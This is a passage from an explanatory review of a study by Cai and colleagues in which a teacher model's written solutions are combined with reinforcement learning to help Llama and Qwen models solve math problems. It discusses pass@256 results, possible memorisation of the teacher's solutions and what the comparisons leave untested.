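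The results of ordinary reinforcement learning also varied too much for the average to describe them well. For Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the teacher-guided method raised it to 88.0%. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks without a teacher and beat the teacher-guided method on two of them.

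### What the teacher contributed

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning cannot separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of better-chosen problems or repeated rounds. Cai and colleagues did not test a model that was only fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions, or one that went through the same rounds without those solutions. They also did not name the teacher, so readers cannot tell how much more capable it was than the students.

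Their explanation is that the solutions make a first success possible and reinforcement learning then makes it reliable. This is plausible, because if fine-tuning raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of a mixed group of 16 attempts rises from 0.16% to 14.9%. If the explanation is right, the teacher supplied the new solution and reinforcement learning made it more frequent, which is compatible with the view that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model can already produce.

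Of the training problems that were Beyond at the start, 77 became solvable for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by the end. The teacher had written solutions to 60 Beyond problems over the three rounds, so the model may have remembered some of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, 21 problems became solvable and the teacher had written 40 solutions. For Qwen3-8B, 44 became solvable and the teacher had written 60. Remembering particular solutions cannot explain gains on the separate test problems, but learning something more general from the teacher could.

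The first round for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that the lesson was more likely a change in working habits or answer format than new mathematics. The model was fine-tuned on 25 solutions and then practised only on problems from the Beyond group, which initially contained 113. Afterwards, it solved 1,070 training problems at the first attempt, up from 141. Twenty-five solutions are unlikely to have taught the mathematics needed for more than 900 other problems, but the teacher's instructions covered both working habits and answer format. The number of Beyond problems fell to 41 in that round and then rose slightly to 43 and 45, so the next two rounds of teaching and reinforcement learning brought no further expansion on the training set.
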